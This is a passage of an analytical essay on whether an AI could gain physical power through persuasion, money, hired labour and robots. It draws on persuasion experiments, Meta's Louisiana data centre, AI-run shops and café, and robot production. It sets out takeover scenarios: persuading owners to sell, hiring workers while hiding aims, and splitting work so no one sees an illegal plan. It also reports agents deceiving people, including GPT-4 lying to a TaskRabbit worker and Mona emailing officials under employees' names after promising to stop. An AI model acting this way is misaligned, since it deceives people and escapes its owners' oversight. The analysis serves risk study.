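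The AI clearly did better than the canvassers, though the exact ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. But across 1,528 conversations, the AI raised only roughly £325 more than neutral chats would have. The same canvassing firm had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023, or about £36 per donor. That average excludes people who refused, so it isn't directly comparable, but it shows how much more fundraisers normally ask for. About four and a half months after the experiment, participants received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it participants donated.

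*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults that tested whether AI could persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive updates. Compared with a neutral conversation, a conversation with a persuasive AI made them 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the other.

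In the first of these experiments, participants could also do a dull task, clicking a screen up to 100 times to raise more money for the organisation behind the petition. Those who had talked to the persuasive AI made only 2.3 more clicks, and the difference could have been due to chance once the petition on child poverty was excluded.

Changes in opinion also didn't reliably predict action in the petition experiments. The models and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. Of eight strategies, supplying facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting people to sign, although it still increased signing. The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who disagreed, but most of the signatures it won came from people who already agreed. If half the town wants the drinks company's new plant but hasn't told the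 council, an AI could be very useful for getting them to speak up. The experiments are little evidence that it could persuade an unwilling landowner to sell.

Shopping gives a similar contrast between a free choice and one that costs something. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive. The researchers had secretly picked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored books. When an ordinary search page ranked these books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, about what chance would produce. When a chatbot was told to promote them, 61.2% did.

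The researchers then offered everyone a dollar in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no reliable difference between groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of real conviction, because people the chatbot had persuaded valued their books as much as anyone else did. That is reasonable, but although the chatbot was very good at steering a choice among free books, it did not make people noticeably more willing to give up a dollar for one.

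*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) came slightly closer to testing persuasion against people's own interest. It reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, America and India. Gemini 3 Pro argued for a political position, an investment or a health supplement assigned by the researchers, whether or not it suited the person. People who talked to the AI were more likely to stake a small bonus on their investment plan than a comparison group who read cards that favoured one side. The AI did not reliably increase the number who gave up money for a political cause or a supplement.

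Akbulut and colleagues also told the model in some conversations to use manipulative tactics, such as guilt, fear and false urgency. In the political conversations, these tactics appeared in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% when it had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. The extra manipulation usually made no difference to how well the model persuaded people, and appeals to guilt and fear tended to go with less success.

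### What has happened to a 2025 forecast

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple tools, at persuading people to act against their self-interest. A broader version of the forecast, covering persuasion in general, no longer holds for written conversations, where AI has beaten champion debaters at changing opinions and professional canvassers at raising small donations.

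The claim about self-interest still stands, mainly because nobody has properly tested it. Narayanan and Kapoor had criticised earlier research for this, arguing that tests in which people give a £20 bonus to charity are little guide to how they would respond to dangerous requests, since people often give to charity anyway. The donation experiment with a £1 bonus has the same weakness. The debaters also worked alone and could not copy and paste, because the researchers had disabled it, so nobody has yet seen how a well-organised team with prepared answers would do.

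The evidence should still make us less confident in the forecast. Skilled humans had no advantage over AI in short text conversations with strangers, though before 2026 it was reasonable to expect that people's long experience of one another would give them one that AI would struggle to match. A defender of the forecast now has to explain why humans would have an advantage when the stakes are higher. Trust built over time is one possible explanation, but an AI might be able to build that too.

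### Time with people

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes argues that persuasion is limited by a shortage of time for personal interaction. Brief contacts such as advertisements and canvassing seem to change few people's politics. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. Friends and partners probably have far more influence, but a campaign cannot form a close relationship with every voter.

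Barnes, who credits many of the ideas to the researcher Carl Shulman, describes a companion that becomes emotionally important to its user over several months and influences them about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. She also describes an assistant that earns trust on questions the user can check, until the user relies on it for questions they can't check and lets it decide which news they see. Either system could have this influence without being more persuasive than the best humans, because it can spend more time with people than any human persuader could.

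Barnes also argues that an AI doesn't need to convince someone permanently in one conversation, as long as the person trusts it more than other sources and comes back before the effect wears off. In 2021 she estimated a 30% chance that each of these systems would be technically possible well before AI could make long-term strategic plans. She gave a 15% chance to a stronger system that half of people would come to trust over all their other sources, even after a warning that it might be lying. She called these numbers "very made-up".

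A chatbot with more than a billion weekly users removes much of the bottleneck Barnes had in mind. If a billion people each talked to it for ten minutes a week, the conversations would total about 167 million hours, the working time of more than four million full-time canvassers. At the £140 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid their canvassers, that much human conversation would cost about £23 billion a week.

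People also act on what chatbots tell them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. Following such advice could be costly if, for example, it meant leaving a job. But the results are self-reported, and people were getting advice on their own problems, so they presumably expected to benefit. A chatbot pursuing its own goals would have to misuse people's trust that its advice is meant to help them.

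Even when people spend time with a chatbot, it may not be able to use that time for persuasion. Most people open a chatbot because they want help with something, and may leave if it keeps bringing up the drinks company's plant. The company also doesn't own the chatbot, so it would have to pay for influence over the answers, which would give much of the power to the chatbot's owner. An AI using the conversations for its own ends would have to do so without that owner noticing.

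It also isn't clear how much repeated conversations add. Suppose one conversation moves an opinion by 10 points and 40% of the change is left a month later (the *Science* study found 36% to 42%). If the effects simply add up, monthly conversations would eventually shift the opinion by about 17 points just after each one and 7 points just before the next. That is useful in an election, but it doesn't suggest that someone would give up their house. The effects might compound if trust grew with each conversation, or weaken if people got bored. Hackenburg and colleagues leave this question to future research.

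### Suspicion, rivals and guarded targets

*Risks from AI persuasion* argues that our ancestors gained from manipulating others and lost from being easy to manipulate, so we shouldn't expect simple tricks to make people change important behaviour after a short talk with someone they don't trust. Barnes notes that MKUltra, the CIA's Cold War research into mind control, had little success, although she suspects it wasn't run very carefully.

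In current experiments, suspicion has offered limited protection. Fewer than a quarter of the people whom the chatbot steered towards sponsored books reported noticing any bias. In another version, the researchers warned people in advance and labelled the sponsored books, and 55.5% still chose one, a drop small enough to be due to chance. But a reader choosing a free book has little reason to be careful, while a factory owner has more at stake and can ask a lawyer, get a second valuation and wait a month before deciding.

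Fraud shows that caution sometimes fails even when a lot is at stake. Romance fraudsters persuade some victims to repeatedly send money against their own interest over many months, often after long, friendly exchanges of messages. This fits Barnes's view that time matters. But fraudsters can approach huge numbers of people and pursue only those who respond, which an AI that needs to persuade one particular safety inspector can't do.

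Competing persuaders may also cancel each other out. The drinks company's AI could argue for a new plant while the residents' AI argues against it, and since small models can learn to persuade well, the residents might not need much money. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the makers of the best systems could still gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. The arguments also cancel out only if people hear both sides, and someone who gets all their advice from one assistant may hear only one.

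Few people control factories, power stations and armies, and many of them have staff who screen their messages and check their decisions. An average effect on thousands of paid volunteers is weak evidence of how any one of these people would respond. But an AI that would accept any factory needs only one owner to agree. Suppose, with invented figures, that it approaches owners one at a time, and each has a 1% chance of agreeing, a 10% chance of alerting the authorities and an 89% chance of ignoring it. Its chance of getting a yes before someone raises the alarm is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%, even if it never runs out of owners. If it became ten times as persuasive and the risk of an alarm stayed the same, its chance would rise to 50%. The AI's success therefore depends on how often a refusal leads to an alarm, as well as on how persuasive it is.

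Elon Musk predicted on 19 October 2026 that "super persuasive" superintelligences will overwhelm many people, possibly including him, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026). He offered no evidence and did not name a system that could do this. In tests that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026, an AI agent pressured a real software maintainer, who refused. One refusal is weak evidence that people can resist, especially since future systems may be more persuasive.

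### An experiment with something to lose

To find out whether AI can get people to make large sacrifices, researchers would have to give it months with people who have a lot to lose. They might randomly assign 999 small-business owners to three equal groups. One group would talk regularly with an AI, another would talk just as much with a skilled human negotiator, and the third would have no persuader. The AI and the negotiators would try to get owners to sell a stake in their business for much less than the stake was worth, and then to keep making concessions. The researchers would count signed contracts and money, and check a year later whether the owners still stood by their decisions.

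Even this might be too small. If none of the 333 owners in the AI group gave in, the true rate could still be almost 1%, and an AI that could persuade one owner in a hundred would be dangerous if it could approach thousands of them.

The owners would also have to believe that their losses were real, because people take risks more easily when they expect to get their money back. Nobody could properly consent to such an experiment without learning what it was for. Akbulut and colleagues say that causing real harm in experiments on people is indefensible, which is why they used small bonuses and invented products. Psychologists accepted more harm in the early 1960s, when Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give another person what they believed were dangerous electric shocks. In the best-known version, 26 out of 40 volunteers went to the highest setting. Many were severely distressed, and an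 ethics board today would be very unlikely to approve the experiment.

Companies could allow a safer test. Many already send their staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks. The drinks company could let an AI spend several months trying to talk its payments staff into breaking the rules, with any transfers going to an account the company controls. The staff would believe the risk was real, but the company would lose no money. It would have to promise beforehand not to punish anyone who gave in, and some people would still be upset to learn that a colleague they had come to trust was part of a test. Because the money would be the company's, the experiment would show whether AI can get people to risk their jobs, but not whether it can get them to give up their own property.

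## What advertising revenue has already built

The closest real examples of the path from advertisements to factories are Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and Alphabet, which owns Google and YouTube, though people run both companies. Both earn most of their money from advertising and are among the world's largest builders of data centres, the huge buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services.

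Both companies got rich mainly by selling advertising space to others, rather than by advertising their own products. Meta (2026) reported that about 3.6 billion people used at least one of its apps on an average day in December 2025, and businesses pay to reach them. Meta spent only about 6% of its revenue on marketing and sales. The drinks company would be one of its customers, and the eBay experiments showed that a customer may keep paying for advertisements that lose money. So Meta's fortune is good evidence of how much businesses will pay for a chance to persuade people, but weaker evidence of how well the persuasion works.

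### What the two companies earn and spend

The table combines Meta's and Alphabet's published results for 2025 with their latest plans for 2026. *Capital expenditure* is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, machines and chips.

| | Meta | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising revenue, 2025 | $196.2 billion | $294.7 billion |
| Advertising as a share of all revenue, 2025 | 97.6% | 73.2% |
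| Capital expenditure, 2024 | $39.2 billion | $52.5 billion |
| Capital expenditure, 2025 | $72.2 billion | $91.4 billion |
| Capital expenditure planned for 2026 | $135–145 billion | $195–205 billion |

Alphabet expected in February 2026 to spend $175–185 billion that year, according to its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026). It raised the plan to its current level in July and kept it there in October, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*. The two companies together planned to spend at least $330 billion in 2026, more than three and a half times what they spent in 2024.

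Meta and Alphabet are spending more on capital projects than their businesses currently bring in. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta took in $32.8 billion in cash from its operations and spent $34.9 billion on capital projects (Meta, 2026). Alphabet took in $42.3 billion and spent $51.4 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*. Alphabet also borrowed $28.7 billion and sold $12.4 billion in new shares. Investors are therefore paying for part of the construction, presumably because they expect these businesses to keep making money.

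Advertising also accounts for less of Alphabet's building than it used to. Quarterly revenue from its cloud business, which rents computing power to other companies, doubled in a year to $30.7 billion. Advertising's share of Alphabet's total revenue fell to about 64%. Some of Alphabet's new data centres serve customers who pay for computing directly. Meta has no comparable business, so it is a clearer example of advertising revenue paying for buildings.

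### From farmland to a data centre

Meta's largest project is Hyperion, a data centre under construction in Richland Parish, a poor rural district in north-east Louisiana with about 20,000 residents. A Bloomberg report, summarised in Chowdhry's *Meta*, traces the project to 2023, when chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told employees he wanted a million Nvidia AI chips working together. Meta then had to find enough land and electricity for them.

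Louisiana badly wanted Meta's data centre. Sierra Club's *In Rural Louisiana, Meta’s New Data Center Promises Growth* reports that the state rewrote its zoning laws and exempted new data centres from sales tax. In an announcement by the state's business recruitment agency, Louisiana Economic Development, a local development official said Meta chose the area for its cheap, reliable energy, flat land and business-friendly governor. Meta initially planned to spend $10 billion on a 2,250-acre site.

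Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, a profile by a research organisation that tracks AI, follows the construction through satellite images and official filings.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Crews begin clearing the land |
| August 2025 | State regulators approve three gas power plants |
| October 2025 | Crews are laying foundations for the main buildings |
| April 2026 | Two buildings have finished roofs, and crews are installing the cooling |
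| September 2026 | No computers are running yet |
| January 2028 | Expected opening of the first phase |

The power plants belong to Entergy, the local electricity company. *Louisiana Greenlights Massive Power Projects for Meta Data Center* (Broehl, 2025) reports that in August 2025 the Louisiana Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, approved 2.25 gigawatts of gas power and at least 1.5 gigawatts of solar for the project. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The commission hurried the decision after Entergy argued that a delay might send Meta to another state, according to a Citigroup analysis described in Insurance Journal's *Entergy to Build Three Gas Plants for Meta’s Biggest Data Center* (2025).

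In March 2026 Entergy agreed to build seven more gas plants for Meta, bringing the total to ten. Fortune (2026) calculated that the ten plants would increase Louisiana's entire generating capacity by more than 30%. Meta also bought another 1,400 acres. In July it raised the data center's planned capacity from just over two gigawatts to five, according to RTTNews' *Meta Expands Louisiana AI Data Center To 5 GW* (2026). Sweezy's *Meta Expands Louisiana AI Data Center Into A $50 Billion Megaproject* (2026) reports that the announced cost had by then risen from $10 billion to $27 billion and then to more than $50 billion.

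These are still plans. The local radio station KPEL reports that Meta expects the expanded project to be fully operational by 2036. Epoch AI has so far found no concrete evidence that all five gigawatts will be at this one site.

### Dollars, megawatts and years

Epoch AI estimates that the first phase will cost $61.8 billion, including the chips, and supply 1,632 megawatts to the computers. That is roughly $38 million per megawatt. The time from clearing the land to opening is almost exactly three years, or more than four counting from when Zuckerberg set the goal.

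So $1 billion buys about 26 megawatts of working data centre, after a wait of three years. If the drinks company saved its whole $1 billion annual profit, it would need about 62 years to afford Hyperion's first phase. Meta's operations brought in $115.8 billion in cash in 2025, so Meta could earn enough for the first phase in a little over six months, though it would still have to wait three years for the building.

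The rate depends on projections, because no part of Hyperion is running. Meta's own figures, $50 billion for five gigawatts, work out to just $10 million per megawatt, probably because the $50 billion leaves out most of the chips. The state's announcement, EIN Presswire's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*, doesn't specify whether they are included. If they aren't, the land, buildings and equipment account for roughly a quarter of the cost and the computers for the rest. At Epoch AI's rate, five gigawatts would cost about $190 billion. The headline of Chowdhry's article gives a similar figure, $200 billion, without specifying what it covers.

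The infrastructure around the building costs money too. Meta has agreed to pay for building the ten gas plants, and WWNO's *Louisiana PSC kills ruling* (2026) mentions an estimated $13 billion for transmission lines and related equipment. KPEL reports another $1 billion for roads, water and sewage. A company that put the same building beside an existing power station with spare capacity would avoid some of this, so the Louisiana rate needs adjusting before it is applied to other sites. It is an even poorer guide to chemical plants or car factories, which need different machines and have to find buyers for what they make.

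### Why twice the money doesn't halve the wait

Suppose the drinks company still has to wait three years for its transformer, while the building takes two. If it doubles the construction budget and hires a second crew to finish the building in one year, the plant still opens after three, because it can't run without the transformer.

The company could pay the manufacturer to move it up the queue, but then another customer has to wait. If manufacturers can make only 100 transformers a year and every customer doubles its budget, the price may double while the number of transformers stays at 100. Manufacturers can build more factories, but that takes time, and they have to believe the orders will still be there when the factories open.

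Extra money does help a company build more things at once. With twice the budget, Meta could start two sites on the same day and open both three years later. A company's spending can therefore grow much faster than any one building goes up. Once the sites start competing for the same turbines, chips or electricians, the extra money mostly raises the prices the company pays for them.

Straight Arrow's *Louisiana utility’s plan to buy Texas power plant derailed over ratepayer cost* reports that gas turbines are already scarce and that a new gas plant can take up to five years to build. Entergy tried to avoid the wait by buying Cottonwood, an existing 1.26-gigawatt plant in Texas, for $1.8 billion. Entergy said it needed the plant for ordinary growth in demand, but testimony gathered by the regulator attributed the need mainly to Meta. The purchase would have added about $9 to the average household's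 monthly bill. Entergy withdrew the proposal after protests, though it hopes to try again. Buying Cottonwood would have given Entergy power sooner than building a new plant, but it would not have increased the total supply.

*Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that one of Entergy's gas plants for Meta is 63% over its original estimate because of ground conditions, labour and equipment, not because the plant has become any larger. The project had also secured rights of way over only 41 of the 320 tracts it needed, and a lawsuit sought to force owners to sell. A landowner who refuses can delay a line or pipe many miles long, however much has been spent on the rest.

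Memory chips may be scarce for longer. Reuters reported in August 2026 that SK Hynix, a South Korean company and one of the main suppliers of memory for AI computers, expects a shortage through 2030. SK Hynix profits from high prices, so its forecast deserves some caution. But new memory factories take years to build, so a data centre company can't end a shortage quickly even if it pays for a new factory.

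Skilled workers are another limit. About 3,700 people have worked on Hyperion so far, according to Sweezy, and the state expects 7,500 at the peak, more than a third of the parish's population. Most of the workers will have to come from elsewhere. Meta is paying for training at a local college, but an apprentice electrician usually needs several years to qualify. Higher wages can attract electricians from other projects much sooner, but that moves the shortage to those projects.

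It isn't clear which of these limits how quickly Hyperion can open. Epoch AI expected that the grid could supply 1,800 megawatts to the site by December 2026, about a year before the first phase opens, and it assumes the new gas turbines will mainly serve as backup. If so, buildings, cooling or chips may determine when the first phase opens, rather than electricity. Power is more likely to limit the later phases, because they depend on seven plants that regulators haven't yet approved.

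Some delays come from people who don't want data centres built. Sweezy cites a Gallup poll in which about seven in ten Americans opposed having one nearby, and says that dozens of local governments have temporarily banned new ones. In August 2026, KUT News reported that the governor of Texas had paused approvals for connecting data centres to the grid. A company can't get past such a pause by paying more for turbines, but it can wait, try to change the governor's mind, or build in another state. Louisiana feared Meta would build elsewhere when it hurried the company's power plants through approval.

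### How far the example goes

Meta's project in Louisiana offers a lot of support for the view that money is enough to reshape the physical world. Less than two years after announcing it, Meta, which makes its money from advertising, had turned thousands of acres of farmland into a construction site and secured a utility's commitment to ten power plants. It did this without a secret AI or unusual skill at persuasion. Meta offered jobs and tax revenue, and officials did much of the remaining work. Teachers in the parish recently received bonuses of up to $50,000, which RTTNews says Meta attributed to higher tax revenue from the development.

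Officials have also protected the project from scrutiny. *Tracked changes* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that an Entergy executive ghostwrote a motion for the commission that regulates Entergy, in support of Meta's project, and that the governor signed a non-disclosure agreement. When campaigners demanded Meta's figures on jobs, economic benefits and electricity demand, an administrative judge recommended that the commission let them see the figures. Meta's lawyers said the figures were irrelevant to the decision and might reveal business secrets. The commissioners sided with Meta by three votes to one.

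This fits the willing-handover case better than Bostrom's picture of an AI that gets its way by manipulating people. Officials had their own reasons to want the money, and states that compete for an investor have less bargaining power than one state would have alone. But officials could still say no. The commission was due to vote on the seven additional gas plants on 16 December 2026, and opponents had asked a judge to stop the vote, arguing that the commission adopted its fast-track procedure without telling the public (Hawkins, 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*).

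Sceptics can point out that before Meta arrived, it had spent about twenty years building services that billions of people use, and it already ran large data centres elsewhere. It could hire contractors with experience of such buildings, buy chips from Nvidia and rely on a utility that already served more than a million customers. It also had a good credit rating and a legal department. An AI that suddenly acquired $60 billion might have none of those relationships, and would probably have to explain where the money came from.

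Data centres are also unusually convenient for a rich company to build. Much of the cost goes on computers that other companies know how to make, and the owner can sell the finished centre's services over a cable. But a data centre can't produce physical goods such as turbines, memory chips or bottled drinks. Alphabet designs some of its own AI chips, but it pays contract manufacturers to make its equipment. Even a company that owned every data centre in the world could still depend on other companies for nearly everything inside them.

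Both companies have tried to build other things, with mixed success. Meta's Reality Labs division, which makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses, lost almost $37 billion in 2024 and 2025 combined, on revenue of less than $4.4 billion. Advertising profits covered those losses, but they didn't make people want headsets. Alphabet has done better with Waymo, its self-driving taxi service, which provided more than 400,000 rides a week by February 2026 and had reached 15 American cities by October. Google began that work in 2009, so even one of the richest companies in the world needed well over a decade to turn advertising money into a useful new kind of machine.

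## Who does the physical work: hired people and robots

Meta pays contractors to build its data centres. An AI with money but no body would have to hire people too, or use robots. Most of the evidence on hiring comes from small businesses that companies have let AI agents run since 2025.

### A shop in a fridge

In an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic let a version of its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents with real money. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, nearly all of whom worked for Anthropic.

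Anthropic reports that Claudius lost money. The AI passed up $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount. When someone pointed out that employees made up 99% of its customers, it announced it would scrap discount codes, but brought them back within days.

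People did all the physical work. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge when Claudius asked by email. They also posed as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, so it never had to find a supplier willing to deal with an AI.

Later in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs gave Claudius newer models and better tools. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in this second phase, weeks with losses largely disappeared and the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped much less. It cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds, and it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. That is a problem for Karnofsky's idea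 of an AI workforce made of copies, because a copy may not notice a mistake that the original would also make.

Staff still had to rescue the agents. Claudius tried to hire a colleague as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, and the two agents nearly agreed to a contract on the future price of onions, which a 1958 US law forbids. Anthropic never let Claudius pay suppliers itself, so that a person would check each purchase. Claudius was also easy to persuade. *Wall Street Journal* reporters who took over the testing talked a machine into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

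### A boutique and a café

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to real premises with human staff. It gave $100,000 and a bank card to Luna, an agent that also runs on Claude, and told it to open a profitable shop in San Francisco. Luna chose the goods, advertised for staff and held about 20 video interviews with its camera off, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). The shop, Andon Market, opened in April.

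TechStory reports that Luna used TaskRabbit and Yelp, two websites for hiring local help, to find contractors to paint the walls and put up shelves. (In a 2023 test, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight to get a TaskRabbit worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots.) RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents book people directly. Hiring people this way doesn't take unusual persuasion, because they want the work. But the agent relies on a system that people built and run, including how the site handles payments and complaints.

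Agents have organised events too. In June 2025, agents in a public experiment called AI Village arranged a story reading in a San Francisco park. About two dozen people came, and a human volunteer hosted it.

Luna had considerable help from Andon Labs. The company's staff signed the lease and helped with permits, as co-founder Lukas Petersson acknowledged in an interview quoted by SFist (2026). Andon Labs, not the agent, is the legal employer and guarantees the workers' pay, according to Fortune (2026). It also runs software that compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts staff when Luna breaks them. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that the company had to step in several times because Luna overlooked employment law.

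The shop took in about $20,000 in its first five months. The AI cost about $20,000 to run, and rent at $7,500 a month comes to $37,500 over the same period. Luna priced one history book at $48, although it normally sells for $25. By August, $61,186 of the original money remained, according to LobsterBlog, which cites a report in *TIME*.

Luna also managed its staff badly. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that Luna approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop. One employee, Kaia Rivera, told the *New York Times*, "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation." *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts and that Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. LobsterBlog adds that Luna first recommended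 a formal warning and suggested dismissal only after a manager at Andon Labs asked a leading question. People then reviewed the decision and carried it out, so the firing is poor evidence that an AI can discipline a workforce.

*On Running a Real Business*, a blog post in the name of the agent, Luna, gives a more flattering picture. In it, Luna makes dozens of decisions a day without asking anyone, including ordering tinned seafood and changing staff schedules, and goes to its human "Board" when something like the checkout breaks. This may well be accurate, but a business that would close without human help still depends on it, even if people step in only once a month.

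Andon Labs put Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café in Stockholm. AP's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits and hired baristas. It also ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and tins of tomatoes that the café didn't use in any dish. By May, the café had taken in more than $5,700 but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, mostly because of one-off costs. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

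Mona's biggest early obstacle was legal identity. Many Swedish businesses and public offices require BankID, an electronic identity that belongs to a person. tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI* says Mona signed a three-year electricity contract without comparing prices because the supplier didn't ask for BankID. Mona needed people's help to register the business and file its taxes. It also emailed officials under the names of Andon Labs employees, apparently because it expected the officials to take a real person more seriously. After a warning, it promised to stop, but then used another colleague's name.

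The losses are weak evidence that AIs manage businesses badly. Plenty of new cafés lose money under human managers, and nobody ran a matching shop under a human manager for comparison. Better models may also do better, as they did with Claudius. According to etailment, Petersson says that more ruthless models made more money in tests. But these experiments show that people will apply for a job with an AI boss and follow its instructions. The staff knew that a company backed their wages, and they might have felt differently about an AI without a company behind it.

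### What comes with hired labour

Suppose the drinks company's AI wants 1,000 people to build a plant. If it has the money and enough people are looking for work, it can hire them much as any company would, and hiring 2,000 would cost about twice as much. This makes hired labour the fastest way to turn money into physical work today, but each hire also brings obligations and risks.

The most obvious problem for an AI acting against its owner's wishes is the contract. Builders want to know who will pay them if the project stops halfway and whom they can sue. The drinks company can answer both questions, but the AI would have to find someone to sign for it, and that person could cheat it or go to the police.

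Large workforces also need managers. If one person can supervise ten others, 1,000 workers need 100 supervisors, ten managers above them, and one boss, or 111 people in management. An AI could take over much of this work because it can message all 1,000 workers at once, at any hour. Judging by Luna's record, current agents would probably struggle with the difficult part, noticing when someone isn't doing the job and acting on it.

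Experienced workers also have skills they can't fully put into words, as Grace pointed out about factories. A machinist may hear that a cutting tool is about to fail, and a plasterer knows by feel when a wall is ready for the next coat. An AI could guide beginners through headsets, as in *AI 2027*, which would probably help with tasks that people can see and describe. It would help less with tasks that depend on touch if the AI, like the beginner, has never felt the material.

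Workers can also report what they see. Suppose the plant has an illegal purpose, and each worker independently has one chance in a thousand of finding out and reporting it. The chance that none of 1,000 workers does so is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 7,500 workers, the number that Louisiana expects at the peak of Meta's project, the chance falls below one in a thousand. An AI could improve its odds by splitting the work so that nobody sees the whole plan, as Tegmark's Omega Team does. If the plant is legal and looks like any other, workers have nothing to report, so this risk hardly matters to a company that builds openly.

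### What robots can do now

Industrial robots work the same way no matter who owns the plant. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, reports 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. The previous year's total was 4,664,000, according to an IFR release on Presseportal, so the total rose by only about 400,000. This suggests that roughly a third of the new robots replaced old ones.

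Most of these machines are arms that stay in one place and repeat a programmed movement, such as welding the same joint on every car. Professional service robots are spreading too. IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026) reports that companies shipped almost 250,000 of them in 2025, up 24%. Nearly half move goods around places such as warehouses.

Humanoid robots get far more attention, but very few exist. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates how many robots of each kind companies made in 2025 and how fast production has been growing.

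| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly production to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | About 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | About 3.5 years |

Denain and Rivière warn against relying on the trend in humanoid robots because it starts from almost nothing. Most buyers want the robots for research or marketing, since the machines can't yet do much useful work.

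Robot makers' videos usually show a successful attempt, so they are a poor guide to what robots do reliably. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest run by academic researchers, scored robot-control software on 50 household tasks in a realistic simulation and gave partial credit for unfinished work. The winning entry scored 26%. Newer systems may do considerably better, but real kitchens are harder to work in than simulated ones. A welding arm in a car factory, by contrast, can work for years with very few errors because engineers have removed almost everything unexpected from its surroundings.

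Reliability largely determines how many people must stay to look after the robots. Suppose a robot does one job a minute and a person needs five minutes to clear up each failure. If the robot succeeds 99% of the time, it fails about once every 100 minutes, so one attendant can look after at most 20 robots. At 99.9%, the attendant can look after up to 200. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time would look impressive in a video, but an attendant could manage only two of them.

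### Robots that build robots

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue in *The industrial explosion* (2025) that robots as capable as people could build more robots. Today, the number of people available to run machines limits how many a country can usefully build. Robots that could both run machines and make more robots would remove this limit. Since each new robot could help make others, their number could grow exponentially.

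They expect this to happen in stages. AI first directs human workers and makes them more productive, which could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and with existing physical technology the whole system of factories and robots could copy itself about once a year. The final stage is the molecular manufacturing that Bostrom assumed in 2003. In a later podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling every week. That would need machines that nobody has built, so current evidence bears only on the yearly figure.

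*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar figure by a different method. Binder is a researcher at Coefficient Giving, which funds work on AI risk. He assumes that AI can do all human mental work, including controlling robots, and that technology otherwise stays as it is. He uses American government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. For example, a bottling plant buys glass, and the glassmaker buys sand and gas. From these tables, he calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they used everything they made to expand.

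In a simplified economy, 100 machines might make 120 more in a year while 20 wear out. That would leave 200, so the economy would double in a year. If people took half of the new machines for other purposes, leaving 60 new ones, the total would rise to only 140. At that rate, doubling would take about two years.

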